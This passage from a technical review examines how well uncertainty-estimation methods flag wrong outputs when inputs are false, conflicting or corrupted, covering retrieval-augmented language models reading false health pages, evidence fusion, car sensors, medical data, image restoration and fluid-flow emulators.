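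Zhou and colleagues had more success with small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to recognise wrong answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the best general version had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 across the three models, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for a score that combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. However, they designed this part of their work for questions without added passages, so it doesn't show that the classifiers can detect the effect of a false passage.

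*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, similarly warns that standard methods may not estimate higher uncertainty when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer.

### False health information from real web pages

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) avoids the problem of artificial falsehoods by using real web pages. It pairs each of 920 yes-or-no health questions with one page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it, such as a page claiming that vaping is harmless. The study tested six openly available models with 4 to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

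| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| False page | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then false page | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| False page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

When given only a false page, the models were wrong more than half the time, and their confidence did not help identify the mistakes. Rejecting the least confident answers lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. These results are for plain confidence, not epistemic uncertainty, but a false page would probably mislead the members of an ensemble in the same direction, since they would all read it.

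The models also handled contradiction badly. Swapping the order of two pages changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers. When Han and colleagues took a prompt containing only a false page and added a correct page before it, four of the six models became more certain, even though the evidence now conflicted. A model's certainty seemed to depend on which page dominated its answer.

Han and colleagues then trained a detector to estimate the probability $r$ that an answer is confidently wrong, using the model's confidence and numerical summaries of the question and the pages. They ranked answers by

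$$s=0.5\,c-0.5\,r$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence. With only false pages in the prompt, answering the best-ranked quarter of questions gave an accuracy 33 percentage points higher than ranking by confidence alone. Answering the best-ranked three quarters gave 7 points.

These gains are probably larger than a real system would see. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages. When prompts contained only false pages, the matching detector had an AUROC of 0.718, but one trained on other arrangements had 0.460, slightly worse than chance. An engineer who runs a medical chatbot doesn't know in advance which prompts contain only false pages, so they can't choose the matching detector. The test set was also small, since a quarter of a fifth of 920 questions is only 46 answers per model.

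### Counting contradiction as uncertainty

If a model doesn't become uncertain when its sources disagree, engineers can calculate the disagreement before the model answers. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, use a small language model to read each passage and score how much evidence it gives for each of $M$ candidate answers. If a passage gives evidence $e_j$ for answer $j$, its belief in that answer is

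$$b_j=\frac{e_j}{M+\sum_i e_i}$$

The passage's uncertainty, which again equals the vacuity, is 1 minus the sum of the beliefs. With two candidate answers and evidence of 8 for one and 0 for the other, the belief in the first is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence, so its uncertainty is 1.

Hossain and colleagues combine two passages using a modified version of Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from several sources. The method multiplies the passages' beliefs and uncertainties. If the passages support different answers with a belief of 0.8 each, the product of these beliefs, 0.64, measures their conflict. The classical rule discards the conflict and rescales the remaining values to add up to 1. Hossain and colleagues instead add some or all of the conflict to the uncertainty. The table shows the combined uncertainty in this example.

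| Two passages, each with uncertainty 0.2 | Classical rule | All conflict counted as uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Support the same answer | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Support different answers | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| One replaced by an irrelevant passage | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When two passages contradict each other, the classical rule gives a lower uncertainty than it would for either passage alone. The new rule gives an uncertainty high enough for the system to explain the disagreement or decline to answer.

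On a set of ambiguous questions, an estimated 34.8% of the system's answers contained invented content, compared with 45.3% for an existing method that checks passages for quality. The share of conflicts resolved rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. Some of the reduction in invented content may come from answering fewer questions, since the system can abstain.

This method detects contradictions between pages, so it misses false claims that no other page contradicts. A single false page leaves the same uncertainty as a single correct one, and two websites that copied the same false claim lower it to 0.04. An ensemble fails in a similar way when all its members make the same mistake.

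### Sensors in cars

A car that combines a camera with radar has the same problem as a chatbot with two web pages. Suppose dirt on the lens hides an obstacle. The camera's network might assign a belief of 0.8 to a clear road, while the radar's assigns 0.8 to an obstacle. The combined uncertainty is 0.11 under the classical rule and 0.68 under the new one. The higher uncertainty would be a good reason to slow down.

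Weighting distances by inverse variance, as in the earlier experiments with processed pictures, can hide a conflict as well. If the camera places a car 40 metres ahead and the radar places it 20 metres ahead, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the merged estimate is 30 metres with a standard deviation of only 1.4. Neither sensor supports that distance. Engineers can check for this by comparing the gap between the estimates with the gap that their reported errors would explain:

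$$\frac{|z_1-z_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}=\frac{20}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\approx 7$$

A gap of seven standard deviations almost certainly means that at least one sensor is wrong or has underestimated its error, but it doesn't show which one. The check also fails if heavy rain misleads both sensors in the same way. These are worked examples, not measurements from a vehicle.

The driving tests by Postels and colleagues, described earlier, used simulated fading daylight, so they provide little evidence about dirty lenses or failed sensors. Fading light changes a scene gradually and evenly, whereas dirt or a raindrop may cover only the part of the picture that contains a pedestrian.

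### Medical images and recordings

The medical tests by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and Fan, described earlier, used real differences between collections of images, such as slides from different manufacturers' scanners. For a hospital that buys a new scanner, these tests are better evidence than tests with artificial blur, but they do not show how the methods handle a malfunctioning scanner.

Bomatter and Gouk studied recordings of brain activity that they had damaged by computer. This damage may be easier or harder to detect than a real fault, as the experiment with typing errors shows. For instance, a loose electrode might affect one channel intermittently, while a computed filter changes the whole recording uniformly.

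### Restoring pictures from instruments

Microscopes and cameras often use a neural network to turn a blurred or coarse measurement into a sharp picture. These systems allow a check that ordinary classifiers do not, because engineers usually know roughly how the instrument blurs a picture. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, used this knowledge to detect corrupted inputs. If $g$ is the restoring network and $F$ is the known blurring process, the method starts with the measurement $x$ and alternates between the two:

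$$y_0=g(x),\qquad x_n=F(y_{n-1}),\qquad y_n=g(x_n)$$

If the measurement is good, blurring the restored picture should give back something close to $x$. If $x$ contains grainy noise, the blurred picture usually cannot reproduce the grain, so $x_1$ differs from $x$. Huang and colleagues ran five cycles and fitted the changes from one cycle to the next with

$$\lVert y_n-y_{n-1}\rVert\approx k^n\varepsilon+b$$

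where $k$ describes how errors grow or shrink per cycle, $\varepsilon$ estimates the network's error and $b$ its bias. A small classifier then used five such numbers to decide whether the measurement was corrupted.

They trained the classifier on photographs with Gaussian noise and also tested it on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Half of the test pictures were corrupted, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

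| Information used | Gaussian: accuracy | AUROC | Salt-and-pepper: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cycles | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Only the difference between $x$ and $x_1$ | 0.600 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 1.000 |

Detection was better on salt-and-pepper noise, which was not used in training, than on the Gaussian noise that was, probably because salt-and-pepper noise is easier to spot. Even the single difference ranked every salt-and-pepper picture correctly, and its accuracy was low only because the threshold had been set on Gaussian noise. The extra cycles improved the ranking for Gaussian noise, but for salt-and-pepper noise they mainly helped with the threshold.

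Huang and colleagues also compared their method with a ResNet-50 trained to detect corruption. The published figures for this network are identical for the two kinds of noise at every level, so one set is probably a copying error. The claim that cycle consistency beat the network on unseen noise is therefore unreliable.

The method does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and it depends on knowing $F$. A smudge on the lens changes $F$, so a good restoration might look inconsistent. Huang and colleagues also warn that the check may miss convincing but false details that a network has added. If blurring removes a false detail, the blurred picture can match the measurement perfectly. In a microscope image, such a detail could be a structure that is not in the tissue.

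### Emulating a fluid flow

Scientists also use networks to replace slow simulations. When the network is uncertain, the program can run the slow simulation instead. False alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare, but here they only add computing time.

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five methods on a network that emulates a fluid at the molecular scale. It consists of an autoencoder, which compresses the velocities in a small volume into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network, which predicts how those numbers change over time. They trained it on the swirls that form behind a cylinder and tested it on three increasingly severe shifts:

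- the same flow farther from the cylinder, where the swirls are weaker
- a steady flow between two plates, with a speed that changes evenly from one plate to the other
- random numbers with no physical meaning

The table gives the AUROC for separating each shift from the familiar flow.

| Method | Weaker swirls | Flow between plates | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autoencoder only** | | | |
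| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| **Both networks** | | | |
| Deep ensemble | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The ensemble worked very well for the autoencoder alone but was nearly useless for the weaker swirls once the recurrent network was added. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks with the same autoencoder, then paired them with different ones. Each autoencoder compresses the flow in its own way, so a recurrent network may incorrectly process the output of one it wasn't trained with. Some of the disagreement therefore came from mismatched networks rather than unfamiliar flows. Training each pair together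 might fix this.

The Laplace approximation's score of 0.004 means that it almost always assigned lower uncertainty to the flow between plates than to the familiar swirls. That flow is simple and smooth, so the network may well predict it accurately. If so, low uncertainty would be correct for an alarm meant to detect prediction errors. The Gaussian process gave the same flow its highest uncertainty, higher even than for random numbers, because it measures distance from the training data.

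The ranking of the methods depends on how Ebert and colleagues set them up. They chose the Gaussian process's settings to separate familiar from unfamiliar flows as clearly as possible, so its near-perfect scores do not show how it would handle an unanticipated shift. Dropout removed only one activation in a thousand, which left little variation to measure, and the Laplace approximation covered at most 30 of the network's weights.
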